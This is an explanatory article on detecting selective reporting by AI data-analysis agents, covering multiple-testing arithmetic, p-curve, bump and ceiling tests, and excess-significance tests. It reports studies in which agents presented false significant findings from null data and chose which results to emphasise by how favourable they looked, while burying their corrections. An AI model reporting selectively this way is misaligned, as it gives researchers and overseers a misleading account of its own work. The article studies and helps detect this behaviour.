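# Detecting selective reporting by AI agents that make many attempts before answering

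## How many hidden attempts change what a reported result means

Selective reporting means choosing which results to report by how favourable they look, without disclosing what else was tried. It is an old and much-studied problem among human researchers, and it has taken a new form now that AI agents analyse data. In these agents, a language model writes code, runs it, reads the output and decides what to do next, until it produces a report. An agent can run a hundred analyses in the time a person needs for a few, and its report may describe only one. A reader who does not know about the other ninety-nine cannot tell how strong the evidence is.

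Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated a randomised trial of an employment-support programme with 2,000 participants at four sites. Half the participants at each site were randomly assigned to the programme. The trial had nine outcomes, including employment, earnings, debt and psychological distress, each measured at 6 and 12 months. The programme's true effect on every outcome was zero. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, received the data, a codebook and a request for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. It compared outcomes, follow-up points and groups of participants, and led with a statistically significant but false effect on 97 of 99 such datasets.

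The tests were sound, so the error came from the choice of what to report. The agent had also written analysis programs for another version of the trial, which had a real effect. On new datasets with no effect, those programs gave significant results 4.1 to 5.9% of the time, which is about right for a 5% test.

An *attempt* here is one analysis, configuration or random seed that an agent tries and whose result it sees. A *run* is one complete session of the agent, from the prompt to the final report, and may contain hundreds of attempts. In data analysis, an attempt usually means trying one *specification*, a complete set of choices about outcome, sample, control variables and statistical model. The simulated trial uses *null data*, which someone has built or shuffled so that the true effect is zero. Every significant finding in such data is therefore a false positive.

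The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect and the analyst had fixed the analysis in advance. By convention, a result is significant when p is 0.05 or less. People tend to remember the first condition but forget the second, which is violated when an analyst tries many analyses and chooses among them. *P-hacking* is trying specifications until one is significant and reporting it as if it were the only one tried. *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a 2019 lecture, dates the recent alarm about p-hacking to "False-positive psychology", a paper by Simmons and colleagues. It also notes that Charles Babbage had already described the practice in his account of the "cook", who makes a hundred observations and picks out the fifteen or twenty that will serve.

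A significant result is evidence of an effect to the extent that it is more likely with the effect than without it. In one version of the trial, the programme raised employment at 12 months by 6.2 percentage points. A test of that one outcome, chosen beforehand, had a *statistical power* of 78.8%, meaning that it gave a significant result that often when the effect was real and of that size. The same test gives a false alarm about 5% of the time, so a significant result is about 16 times as likely with the effect as without it. The agent reported something significant on all 99 usable datasets with the effect and on 97 of the 99 without it, a ratio of 1.02. Someone who initially thought a real effect was as likely as not should be 94% confident after a significant result from the pre-specified test, but barely above 50% after hearing that the agent found something significant.

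This slightly understates the value of the agent's report, which also gives some information by naming an outcome. When there was a real effect, the agent mostly chose an outcome that the programme had changed, though on 12 of the 99 datasets it still led with one that the programme had not changed. Significance alone, however, had become nearly worthless as evidence.

### The arithmetic of many attempts

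Suppose an agent makes k independent attempts on null data, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that none of them is significant is 0.95^k, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k.

When there is no real effect, the probability that at least one of several independent attempts gives a p-value of 0.05 or less passes 50% at 14 attempts and reaches 64% at 20 and 99.4% at 100. More generally, the smallest of k independent p-values falls at or below u with probability 1 − (1 − u)^k, so a reader who knew k could correct the best p-value for the number of attempts.

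Agents that do machine learning usually report a score instead of a p-value, and reporting only the best of many attempts inflates that score. If eight configurations are equally good and their measured scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise, such as from different random seeds, the best score will be on average about 1.4 standard deviations above their true mean. With a true accuracy of 80% and a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best score will average about 81.4%, and an equally good rival method that was run only once will usually look worse.

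| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one p ≤ 0.05 on null data | Threshold each attempt would need to keep that chance at 5% | Expected lead of the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 0 |
| 6 | 26% | 0.0085 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 34% | 0.0064 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.0026 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.0005 | 2.5 |

The chance of at least one false positive rises quickly with the number of attempts, then levels off near 100%. The best score keeps rising, but slowly, and going from 8 attempts to 100 adds only 1.1 standard deviations.

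Real attempts are rarely independent, since they reuse the same data and often differ in one small choice. This overlap slows the rise in the false-positive rate as attempts are added. Morís Fernández and Vadillo (2020), in *Flexibility in reaction time analysis*, simulated how psychologists clean reaction-time data, such as by treating outliers, and found that combining several methods can easily raise the false-positive rate to 17%, which is between the rates for three and four independent tests. An unlimited search is still unsafe when attempts overlap. Deborah Mayo's *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* describes an experimenter who tests after 10 observations, then after 20, then 30, and stops at the first significant result. Each test shares most of its data with the one before, yet an experimenter willing to continue indefinitely will reach significance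 with probability 1, even when there is no effect.

The meaning of a reported result depends on both the number of attempts and how strongly their results influence which one is reported. In one simulation, Gunsilius and colleagues replaced the agent with a mechanical rule that looked at six independent null outcomes, picked the smallest p-value 80% of the time and otherwise picked an outcome at random. At the 5% level, this rule gives a false positive with probability 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.95^6), or 22%, compared with 26% for a rule that always picks the smallest p-value. Selecting the smallest p-value only 80% of the time therefore still produces most of the increase in false positives that selecting it every time would.

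In the employment trial, GPT-6-Luna stated a median of 90 tests when it reported significant findings. Ninety independent tests would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time, which is close to GPT-6-Luna's rate of 97 of 99, though the tests overlapped and the match is probably partly luck. On the same task, Claude Opus 5.5 stated a median of 378 tests when it reported significant findings, but it led with one on only a little over half of the datasets. The number of attempts limits how much selection can inflate the results, and the actual inflation depends on how the agent chooses what to report.

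### Where the selection happens

Hidden attempts are most obvious within a single run. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) instructed agents to work through ten rounds of ten statistical models each, then submit one of the 100 specifications as the final report. Agents without such instructions do something similar less systematically, and their attempts leave traces in the code they ran and the output they read.

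The software around a model can also select results. Some systems that automate machine-learning projects, from idea to written paper, generate many candidate experiments, score them with an internal reward function and continue with the best ones. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two open-source examples, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. In both, the reward function had access to results on the test set, the data held back for final evaluation, and favoured candidates that did well there even when their training or validation results were weak. The model that writes the paper may be given only the one surviving branch and describe it accurately, without doing any selection itself, but the score it reports is still the best of many.

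A user can start twenty runs and show a colleague only one. Miao and colleagues put the cost of one agent analysis at about $1.68 and the time at about 15 minutes, so twenty cost less than $34 and, if run in parallel, take no longer than one. A user can also read a disappointing report, reword the request and try again. Gunsilius and colleagues assume this doesn't happen in their own method, which treats the prompt as fixed independently of the data. They describe such revisions as a further layer of human selection on top of the agent's.

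These layers multiply, so twenty runs that each try 100 specifications put 2,000 attempts behind one report. The record of a single run contains the specifications the agent tried in that run, but nothing about the other nineteen runs. If each run made only one attempt, no individual record would show any sign of selective reporting.

### When many attempts do no harm

Search is a legitimate method, and much of agents' usefulness comes from trying things until something works. But each attempt also has some probability ε of producing a wrong answer that passes the check. The chance that this happens at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − ε)^k, which is the earlier formula with ε in place of 0.05.

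For a mathematical proof in a formal language, ε is practically zero, because a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules. Even if an agent discards ten thousand broken proofs before one passes, the theorem is still proved. (Someone must still check that the formal statement is the intended one, but that has nothing to do with the number of attempts.) The same is largely true of code that passes tests the agent has never seen, as long as the tests cover what matters and the agent can submit only once. If the agent can see the result and submit again, the tests become part of the search, and the agent may end up with code that does little more than fit the tests. Luo and colleagues state the corresponding rule for machine learning, which is to keep the test set separate and use it only once, for the final evaluation.

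Mayo's example of harmless searching is a police DNA database. Investigators compare a DNA sample from a crime with every profile on file and pick out the one that matches. The search improves the inference, though it formally resembles dredging for a significant result, because there was certainly a culprit and the matching procedure is reliable. In p-hacking, there may be no effect to find. Her example holds only while false matches are rare relative to the size of the database. With a false-match rate of one in a million and a million unrelated profiles, the chance of at least one coincidental match is 63%.

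Estimates from a single dataset are at the bad end of this scale. The chance pattern that made a specification look attractive is still there when the agent computes the p-value from the same data, so the test cannot detect the problem. A test on fresh data can, which is why the agent's programs in the employment trial behaved properly on new datasets.

Noisy scores lie in between, and people disagree about how much harm the search does there. Mayo recounts an exchange about machine-learning competitions in which contestants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public part of the test data, while a hidden part decides the final ranking. The philosopher Ben Jantzen argued that this invites something like p-hacking. The computer scientist Ben Recht replied that in theory contestants should be able to climb the public ranking with models that then fail on the hidden data,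 but he does not see this happen in practice and does not know why. Mayo, who calls herself an outsider to the field, noticed that a paper Recht co-authored often found statistically significant, though perhaps small, differences between public and hidden scores.

The size of the test set probably explains part of the disagreement. With 10,000 test questions and 90% accuracy, the sampling error of a score is 0.3 percentage points, and the best of 100 equally good entries gains at most about 0.75 points by chance. The gain is smaller when the entries answer the same questions, because their sampling errors are correlated. With 100 questions, the maximum gain rises to about 7.5 points. An agent that tunes a method on a small benchmark is much closer to the 100-question case.

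### Selection without intent, and what disclosure repairs

All of this can happen even if the agent or person doesn't mean to deceive. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) describe four ways to arrive at a test. Here y is the data, T is the test statistic, and φ is the set of analytic choices (exclusions, controls, which comparison to make).

1. The analyst runs the only test there is, T(y).
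2. The analyst picks one test from many before seeing the data, T(y; φ).
3. The analyst runs one test but would have run a different one had the data come out differently, T(y; φ(y)).
4. The analyst runs J tests and reports the best, T(y; φ_best(y)).

P-hacking means running many tests and reporting the best result. Gelman and Loken claim that most researchers instead run a single test chosen after seeing the data, and sincerely believe they chose it in advance. In their example, a researcher expects Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on a mathematics test depending on whether its questions are about health care or the military. A difference found only among men would fit the theory, and so would one found only among women. Either would seem the natural thing to test once the data had hinted at it. The researcher computes only one p-value and so has not p-hacked. But a p-value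 depends on what would have happened with other data, and with other data the researcher would have run a different test.

Agents sometimes state in writing that they chose which result to emphasize based on what it showed. Gunsilius and colleagues asked GPT-6-Luna whether people in countries with more immigration are less supportive of the welfare state. The agent ran the same regression on six survey questions and described the extra regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". It then led with the question about support for the unemployed because "it has the clearest negative estimate". The agent showed no sign of bad faith, but its choice still depended on the result.

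Disclosing every attempt would repair much of the damage. In its 2016 statement on p-values, the American Statistical Association (ASA) asks researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored, every analysis they conducted and every p-value they computed. It says that no one can draw valid conclusions without knowing at least how many analyses were done and how the reported ones were selected. Readers who know the number of attempts can adjust the reported p-value themselves. If 0.01 is the best p-value from 20 independent attempts, it adjusts to about 0.18, while 0.0001 adjusts to about 0.002, which is still well below the usual 0.05 threshold.

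Correcting for the number of tests an agent ran is only a partial fix, because that number depends on the data. A correction for multiple tests has a guarantee only if the list of tests is fixed beforehand and includes everything the agent might have reported on any dataset. Agents count only the tests they happened to run. On data from a well-known study of minimum wages, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and corrected its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave the same agent random subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. A correction is hard to interpret if it can change that much while the question stays the same. In Gelman and Loken's third procedure, only one test is run, so even an accurate count leaves the p-value unchanged.

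On the null trial, the agents often applied a correction somewhere in the report, although they were not prompted to. But the corrected p-value appeared in the opening lines for only 7 to 25% of the significant findings, depending on the model, and the agents never returned it as their finding.

### The detection problem

A p-value of 0.03 from a single planned test looks identical to a p-value of 0.03 from the best of ninety. Checking the reported analysis for mistakes will not distinguish them, because the chosen specification may be defensible. Miao and colleagues make this point about their own agents, which reached opposite conclusions from the same data in reports that mostly passed methodological review. Readers need to know how many analyses the agent tried and how it chose which one to report, but the final report usually omits both or puts them where few people look.

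Evidence of hidden attempts has to come from outside the individual reported result, and there are three ways to get it. The first is to collect many reports and infer selection from patterns in their p-values. In principle, this detects selection by the agent, the software or the user, but only for the collection as a whole. The second is to read the logs of what the agent ran and any plan it wrote beforehand. These can settle an individual case if they are complete and include the runs that the user discarded. The third is to run the agent again on altered data and see whether its choice follows the results. This isn't possible with human researchers, who can't be made to forget a dataset, but it still doesn't show what the user did between runs.

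## What the distribution of reported p-values can reveal

A set of fifty p-values can reveal selective reporting that a single p-value can't, because some ways of selecting results noticeably distort the distribution. Psychologists and economists have spent more than a decade developing tests for this distortion in research done by people. The tests are best at detecting researchers who stop as soon as a result is significant, and bad at detecting those who run many analyses and keep the smallest p-value. The second practice seems closer to what agents do when asked for a compelling finding.

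### How p-curve works

*P-Curve* (Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, 2014) proposed looking only at the significant p-values in a set of studies. Journals publish few nonsignificant results, and nobody knows what share of them gets published. Any significant result is publishable, so the distribution of p-values between 0 and 0.05 should be informative even when those above 0.05 are missing.

Each p-value in a p-curve must test the hypothesis the researchers set out to test, be independent of the others, and be uniformly distributed when there is no effect. If a study has two correlated outcomes, the analyst therefore includes only one of their p-values, then repeats the analysis with the other to see whether the result changes. Simonsohn and colleagues also ask the analyst to choose studies by a rule fixed in advance, recompute each p-value from the published test statistic, and publish a table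 showing the source of each p-value. Without such rules, an analyst could select p-values to get a preferred result.

If there is no effect, p is at or below 0.05 in 5% of studies, at or below 0.04 in 4%, and so on. Each interval of 0.01 therefore contains 1% of studies, so the distribution of significant p-values is flat. If there is an effect, small p-values are more common than large ones. Simonsohn and colleagues give the example of comparing men's and women's heights in a sample of 100,000, which is far more likely to give a p-value below 0.01 than one of 0.04. Weaker effects and smaller samples make the slope gentler. At 46% power there are about six p-values below 0.01 for every one between 0.04 and 0.05, and at 79% power there are about 18. Statisticians call such a curve *right-skewed* because its long tail is on the right, although most of the p-values are on the left.

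The simplest test of skew counts how many of the significant p-values are below 0.025. If the curve is flat, each has an even chance of falling below 0.025, so five out of five would do so 3% of the time. Fisher's method is more sensitive because it uses the values themselves. The analyst first divides each significant p-value by 0.05, so 0.01 becomes 0.2. The result is the probability, when there is no effect, that a significant p-value would be at least that small. The analyst then adds up the natural logarithms of these rescaled values, multiplies the sum by −2, and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution that has twice as many degrees of freedom as there are p-values. For p-values of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.04, the rescaled values are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.8, and the total is 14.7. If the curve were flat, a total at least that large would occur 2.3% of the time.

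A curve without significant right skew may mean that there is no effect, or only that there are too few p-values. P-curve therefore also tests whether the curve is flatter than it would be if the studies had 33% power. The curve for three p-values of 0.040, 0.045 and 0.049 is flatter than that (p = 0.003), and Simonsohn and colleagues conclude that such a set lacks "evidential value". With p-values of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, neither test is significant, so the result is inconclusive.

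They tried the method on studies from the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. They were suspicious of randomised experiments that reported results only with a control variable, since a researcher might add one after the comparison without it fails. The curve for 20 such experiments was *left-skewed*, with more p-values near 0.05 than near zero (p = 0.031). The curve for 20 studies without such warning signs in their text was strongly right-skewed.

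They interpret right skew as ruling out selective reporting as the sole explanation for the findings, and left skew as suggesting intense p-hacking. Both interpretations rest on their stated assumption that p-hackers mostly stop once they reach significance, rather than continuing to look for the lowest p-value they can get.

### What each way of selecting does to the curve

Suppose an agent analyzes null data, where the p-value of any one attempt is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and makes independent attempts until one is significant. If it keeps going, it will always get a false positive. The earlier failures don't affect where the successful p-value lies between 0 and 0.05, so for any u in that range, the probability that it is at or below u is u/0.05, the same as for a significant result from a single planned test. The p-curve will therefore be flat. A p-curve analysis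 would correctly find no evidence of an effect, but it would also find no sign of p-hacking.

Attempts on the same data usually resemble each other, and this changes the picture. When an analysis just misses, with a p-value of 0.06, dropping a few outliers will usually move it only a little. If that carries it across the line, it will tend to land just on the other side. Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2022), in *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking*, give the formula for a researcher who makes a second attempt only if the first is not significant. For one-sided tests on null data, the height of the curve at a p-value below 0.05 is proportional to

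1 + Φ((1.645 − ρz) / √(1 − ρ²)).

Here z is the test statistic that corresponds to the p-value, ρ is the correlation between the test statistics of the two attempts, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The 1 comes from first attempts that succeed, and the second term comes from second attempts that succeed after a failure. With ρ = 0.9, the curve is 1.43 times as high at 0.05 as at 0.01. With ρ = 0, the second term is constant, so the curve is flat again.

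Simonsohn and colleagues got a stronger left skew by simulating a researcher who adds five participants per group whenever the result is not significant. This way of p-hacking is not very effective, however. Replication Index's *Smart P-Hackers Have File-Drawers and Are Not Detected by Left-Skewed P-Curves* (2021) repeated the simulation with a maximum sample of 200, and only 25% of the studies reached significance.

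Now suppose the agent makes k independent attempts and reports the smallest p-value. Differentiating the earlier formula for the smallest p-value, 1 − (1 − u)^k, gives the height of the curve at p:

k(1 − p)^(k−1).

For any k above 1, this density falls as p rises, so the curve is right-skewed, as it would be for a real effect. The share of significant p-values below 0.025 is (1 − 0.975^k) / (1 − 0.95^k).

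| How the significant p-values arose | Share below 0.025 | Share below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| No effect, one planned test | 50% | 2% |
| No effect, first significant of many independent attempts | 50% | 2% |
| No effect, first significant of two attempts correlated at 0.9 | 44% | 1.5% |
| No effect, best of 20 independent attempts | 62% | 3% |
| No effect, best of 100 independent attempts | 93% | 10% |
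| Real effect, 33% power | 71% | 12% |
| Real effect, 80% power | 89% | 39% |

When well-powered studies test a real effect, 89% of their significant p-values fall below 0.025. Reporting the best of about 83 independent attempts on null data produces the same share. If someone collected 20 significant findings, each the best of 100 null attempts, a simple test that counts the p-values below 0.025 would find significant right skew 99.7% of the time. If each finding were the best of 20 attempts, the test would do so 17% of the time.

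Well-powered studies of real effects produce many more extremely small p-values than picking the best of 100 null results does, as the last column of the table shows. Weak effects are harder to tell from selection. The curve for the best of 20 null attempts is close to that of a real effect studied with about 15% power. About 3% of the significant p-values would fall below 0.001 in the first case and 6% in the second.

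### The argument over the smallest p-value

Ulrich and Miller (2015) raised this objection soon after p-curve appeared, in *p-Hacking by Post Hoc Selection With Multiple Opportunities*. Erdfelder and Heck (2019) summarise their argument in *Detecting Evidential Value and p-Hacking With the p-Curve Tool*. Some researchers run analyses one at a time and stop at the first success, but others run several at once, which modern software makes easy, and report whichever supports their hypothesis most strongly. Choosing the outcome with the smallest p-value causes right skew whether or not the outcomes are correlated, and the skew grows with the number of outcomes. Researchers who are more cautious, and report an experiment only when at least two of its outcomes are significant, will also get right skew from null effects if the outcomes are correlated enough.

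In their reply, *Better P-Curves*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) called reporting only the smallest p-value "a very uncommon problem". They were more concerned about what they called ambitious p-hacking, where a researcher reaches 0.05 and keeps trying analyses to get a smaller p-value. Their blog post *Ambitious P-Hacking and P-Curve 4.0* (2016) argues that this is difficult. In their simulations, lowering the p-value for a nonexistent effect from 0.05 to 0.01 took nine times as many analyses, and the search often failed because the researcher had only 96 alternatives to try.

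They also changed the test by adding a *half p-curve*, which includes only p-values below 0.025. A set of studies now counts as having evidential value if the half curve is significantly right-skewed at the 5% level, or if both the full and half curves are at the 10% level. This helps when each reported result is the best of a modest number of attempts. For the best of 20 null attempts, 56% of the p-values below 0.025 are also below 0.0125, which is not far from the 50% of a flat curve. For the best of 100, the figure is 78%, so the half curve is also right-skewed, as it would be for a real effect.

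The defence of p-curve therefore depends on p-hacking taking a lot of work, but it takes agents very little. In the null employment trial, Claude Opus 5.5 stated a median of 378 tests for its significant findings. This is about four times the 96 analyses available to the simulated human, though the tests overlap and so are worth fewer than 378 independent attempts. The way agents choose among results also matters. In the immigration analysis, GPT-6-Luna chose the clearest estimate, which is much closer to keeping the smallest p-value than to stopping at the first significant one. Gunsilius and colleagues likewise describe selection by agents as concentrating p-values near zero, where p-curve would count them as evidence of an effect.

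### Bumps, cliffs and ceilings

P-curve tests for evidence that effects are real. Other tests are meant to detect p-hacking itself, and the most familiar of these check for an excess of p-values just below 0.05. Masicampo and Lalande (2012) examined 3,627 p-values from three psychology journals and found more between 0.045 and 0.050 than they expected from the rest of the distribution. But it is hard to know how many to expect. *What p-hacking really looks like*, a comment on their paper, points out that the distribution also depends on how many of the studies examine real effects and how much power they have.

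*Detecting p-hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2019) shows that for most common tests, whatever the true effects are, a p-curve without p-hacking never rises as p increases and has no sudden jumps. It never rises because each possible effect size gives a curve that falls or stays flat, so any mixture of effect sizes does too. There are exceptions, such as one-sided tests when many of the true effects go in the opposite direction. The result justifies a simple test that compares the number of p-values between 0.04 and 0.045 with the number between 0.045 and 0.05. If the upper bin holds significantly more, something other than a mixture of effects is responsible.

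Stopping at the first significant result can also produce a sharp drop in the distribution of reported p-values at 0.05, which is a reason to look for one. Suppose an agent makes up to 20 independent attempts on null data, stops at the first significant one, and reports its smallest p-value if none is significant. A single planned test would give a density of 1 everywhere, but this agent's density is 12.8 below 0.05 and falls to 7.5 just above it. The distribution of significant p-values is flat, as it would be for a single planned test, so detecting the drop requires the nonsignificant reports as well.

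An agent that always keeps the smallest p-value creates neither a bump nor a cliff. For this case, Elliott and colleagues derived a maximum height for the curve at each p-value. The maximum exists because the test statistic of a fixed analysis varies from sample to sample around its true value, with a standard deviation of 1, so it cannot fall in the same narrow range very often. For example, p-values between 0.005 and 0.015 correspond to test statistics between 2.43 and 2.81. Even if the true value is in the middle of that range, only 15% of p-values will be between 0.005 and 0.015, and no mixture of effects can raise the share above that. If an agent reports the smallest p-value from 100 independent attempts where there is no true effect, the share is 39%.

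Elliott and colleagues (2022) simulated how often such tests detect p-hacking. In one simulation, there was no true effect and half the researchers p-hacked by choosing among three control variables. Each test started from 5,000 p-values and used those below 0.15. When the p-hackers stopped at the first success, the best test, which combines the ceiling with restrictions on the curve's slope, detected p-hacking 70% of the time, while the two-bin test detected it only 8% of the time. When the p-hackers tried all the options and kept the smallest p-value, the best test's detection rate fell to 4.5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. Fisher's test had essentially no power against any form of p-hacking they simulated.

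Bumps below 0.05 appeared mainly when researchers varied how they calculated the standard error, which changes a p-value only slightly. The ceiling tests did better when the p-hackers had more control variables to choose from. This is mildly encouraging for detecting selective reporting by agents, which usually have far more than three control variables to choose from.

Another of their simulations added journals that published nonsignificant results only a tenth as often as significant ones. The best test's detection rate then rose above 99%, even when researchers kept the smallest p-value. But the test can't show whether the researchers or the journals did the selecting. The same problem arises with a batch of agent reports if the user throws away disappointing runs, because a sharp drop in the number of p-values just above 0.05 could then come from either the user or the agent.

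### The record on human research

*The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science* (Head, Holman and colleagues, 2015) reports the largest search for bumps, using p-values extracted by computer from all the open-access papers in the PubMed database. The curves were strongly right-skewed in every discipline, with only 26% of significant p-values in the upper half of the range. There was also a small bump, with about 55% of the p-values between 0.04 and 0.05 in results sections falling above 0.045. In medicine and health, 1,785 were above 0.045 and 1,477 were below it. The researchers concluded that p-hacking is widespread but probably weak compared with the real effects being studied.

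Bishop and Thompson (2016), in *Problems in using p-curve analysis and text-mining*, questioned what can be inferred from a bump or its absence. They simulated experimenters who measure several outcomes and mention only the significant ones. With uncorrelated outcomes there was no bump, and with correlated outcomes the curve tilted left. This practice could therefore be common in a field without producing a bump. They also objected that text-mining mixes p-values from very different kinds of tests, which makes the combined curve hard to interpret.

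Rounding may partly explain the bump. Authors often give p-values to two decimals, so many sit at exactly 0.04 or 0.05. Head and colleagues left those values out of their two bins. When Elliott and colleagues reanalysed six of the disciplines with the values included, the two-bin test detected no p-hacking in any of them, even after they spread the rounded values out again at random. After this correction, a more powerful test did find signs of p-hacking in biology, engineering and medicine when they used every p-value, but not when they used one per paper.

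The result in economics was similar. Among almost 50,000 tests from three leading journals, 427 had a test statistic of exactly 2, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.046. After Elliott and colleagues corrected for rounding, none of their tests for p-hacking detected it in the full sample.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Ackley, Andrews and colleagues collected 25,288 p-values from abstracts published between 2000 and 2024 for *Trends in the Distribution of P Values in Epidemiology Journals*. The share just below 0.05 fell over the period. They attribute the fall to higher statistical power rather than to an end to p-hacking, which might also have lowered the share.

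The distribution of p-values can be strongly right-skewed even when many of the results were p-hacked. Erdfelder and Heck cite a simulation in which only a third of the studies examined strong real effects and the rest were p-hacked studies of null effects. The combined curve was still markedly right-skewed. They add that a regression that omits a relevant variable can also produce right skew, even with no p-hacking and no effect. This is a particular concern for agents because much of the data people give them is observational.

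### Faults in p-curve's own tests

P-curve's mathematics has also drawn criticism. The 2015 version replaced Fisher's method with Stouffer's, which converts each rescaled p-value to a normal score and adds the scores. A p-value close to 0.05 gets a score so extreme that it can cancel out all the others. Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, give an example with three studies whose test statistics are 4, 3.4 and 1.964. P-curve finds evidential value (p = 0.048). Rounding the third statistic to 1.96 raises the p-value to 0.198, and P-curve no longer finds evidential value. They also show that, because of the half curve, strengthening one study's result can change P-curve's conclusion from positive to negative.

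Morey and Davis-Stober's other main complaint is that people treat a significant p-curve as support for a whole literature, when it shows only that at least one study in the set examined a real effect. In the 186 papers they reviewed, 84% of p-curves indicated evidential value, and only 4% led to the conclusion that it was lacking. They recommend against using the tests at all.

Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, largely agrees that p-curve can behave in these ways but thinks this rarely matters. In his simulations of sets of about ten studies, lowering every p-value by 0.001 weakened the overall result in at most 2.8% of cases. Adding a p-value of 0.04988 to such a set reduced p-curve's power by at most 5 percentage points, and a study with 35% power gives a p-value that close to 0.05 only about once in 2,500 studies. The p-curve app shows how the result changes when the user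 drops the most extreme values.

Researchers still disagree about p-curve's estimates of average power. *Is z-curve just another p-curve* (Replication Index, 2026) reports that p-curve predicted a 91% success rate for the replications in a large psychology project, but the actual rate was 36%. The post attributes the gap to variation in power between studies and recommends z-curve, a rival method that the post's author helped develop. Simonsohn holds that such bias comes from a few studies with extremely high power, and that ordinary variation causes little bias.

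Simonsohn seems right that the edge cases are rare, and the app's check catches some of them. The complaint about interpretation is more serious for agents, because one real effect in a batch of fifty findings could make the batch pass. A better way to combine p-values would not solve the problem that Ulrich and Miller raised, because searching for the smallest p-value really does produce right-skewed p-values.

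### Drawing the curve for an agent

All the p-curves described so far come from human research. A p-curve for agents needs a batch of reports, because one answer supplies only one p-value. The reports should come from the same agent, with the same kind of task and prompt, because mixing models also mixes their ways of selecting results. Each report also needs its own dataset, because p-curve requires independent p-values and fifty runs on one dataset all share the same chance patterns. Reports that give only a benchmark score can't be included, because they have no p-value.

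A batch of agent reports has some advantages over a published literature. Agents leave code that computes the exact p-value, so rounding need not be a problem. Whoever runs the agent can also keep every report, including the nonsignificant ones, and can then look for a sharp drop in the number of p-values just above 0.05 and use the full ceiling.

In the most favourable case, a fairly small batch of reports would be enough to detect selection. Suppose an agent reports the best of 100 independent attempts on each of 40 datasets with no effect, and an auditor has decided beforehand to count p-values between 0.005 and 0.015. The auditor would find 11 or more in that range about 94% of the time, compared with less than 3% if there were no selection. If the auditor has only the significant reports, the ceiling on the chance that an unselected p-value falls in that range rises from 15% to 25%,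 and the auditor would need more than a hundred such reports for the same power. Detection would be harder in real batches, because attempts overlap and some of the datasets contain real effects.

An auditor who knows that the data are null does not need p-curve. The p-values should then be spread evenly from 0 to 1, so an excess of significant ones is direct evidence of selection. P-curve would be most useful on real tasks, where nobody knows which effects exist, but there a right-skewed curve could mean either real effects or an agent that keeps its best result. The number of nonsignificant reports can help separate the two. An agent that reports the best of 20 null attempts produces a curve much like that of a real effect studied with 15% power, but 64% of its reports would be significant, whereas only 15% should be for the real effect.

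## Counting significant results against what power predicts

If twenty studies each have a 50% chance of a significant result, about ten should be significant. Eighteen would be suspicious, even if the eighteen p-values look unremarkable. The excess-significance test calculates the probability of getting at least that many significant results, given the studies' power. Because it uses the number of significant results, it can sometimes detect an agent that always keeps its smallest p-value, whose results tend to look like real effects in a p-curve. But researchers usually have to estimate the power from the same results they suspect.

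### The test and a worked example

Ioannidis and Trikalinos (2007), in *An exploratory test for an excess of significant findings*, designed the test for meta-analyses, which pool studies of the same question. The analyst estimates the true effect, uses it and each study's sample size to calculate that study's power, and adds up the powers of all n studies:

E = power₁ + power₂ + … + powerₙ.

E is the number of significant results to expect if nobody has hidden or massaged anything, and O is the number actually reported. For a large set, the analyst calculates

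(O − E)² / E + (O − E)² / (n − E)

and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. For a small set, the analyst can calculate the exact probability of O or more significant results. If all the studies have the same power, this is a binomial probability. The usual threshold is 0.1 rather than 0.05.

Suppose an agent analyses 20 separate datasets and writes one report on each. The obvious planned test has 50% power each time, so the expected number of significant results, E, is 10, but 18 of the reports are significant. The chi-squared statistic is 64/10 + 64/10 = 12.8, which gives a p-value of 0.0003. The exact test gives the chance of 18 or more significant results, which at 50% power is the same as the chance of 18 or more heads in 20 fair coin flips. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of flips, 190 have 18 heads, 20 have 19 and one has 20, so the chance is 211/1,048,576,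 or about 0.0002.

Milder selection is harder to detect. With 20 reports and 50% power, the test needs at least 14 significant results to cross the 0.1 threshold. An agent whose choices raise its success rate from 50% to 75% will produce at least that many 79% of the time. With 50 reports, the test would detect the selection about 99% of the time.

As with p-curve, each report needs its own dataset. If the agent honestly ran the same planned test 20 times on one dataset, all 20 reports would agree. With 50% power, all 20 results would therefore be significant in half of such batches.

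### Estimating power from suspect results

Selection makes effects look larger than they are, so the studies look more powerful and their success less surprising. If the analyst takes the observed effect at face value, a p-value of exactly 0.05 implies a power of about 50%, and a smaller p-value implies more. In the worked example, suppose the user got 18 significant reports by discarding failed runs. Those reports would have an average estimated power of about 75%, and the other two about 25%, although true power is 50% for all 20. E would rise from 10 to 14, and the binomial chance of 18 or more would rise from 0.0002 to about 0.04.

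This problem is worse in smaller sets. *Replication, statistical consistency, and publication bias* (Francis, 2013) simulated sets of ten experiments with about 50% power. When the sets were complete, the test flagged 5.5% of them using the true effect and 0.5% using an effect estimated from the set. With every nonsignificant experiment removed, it flagged 84% using the true effect but only 8.5% using the estimated effect.

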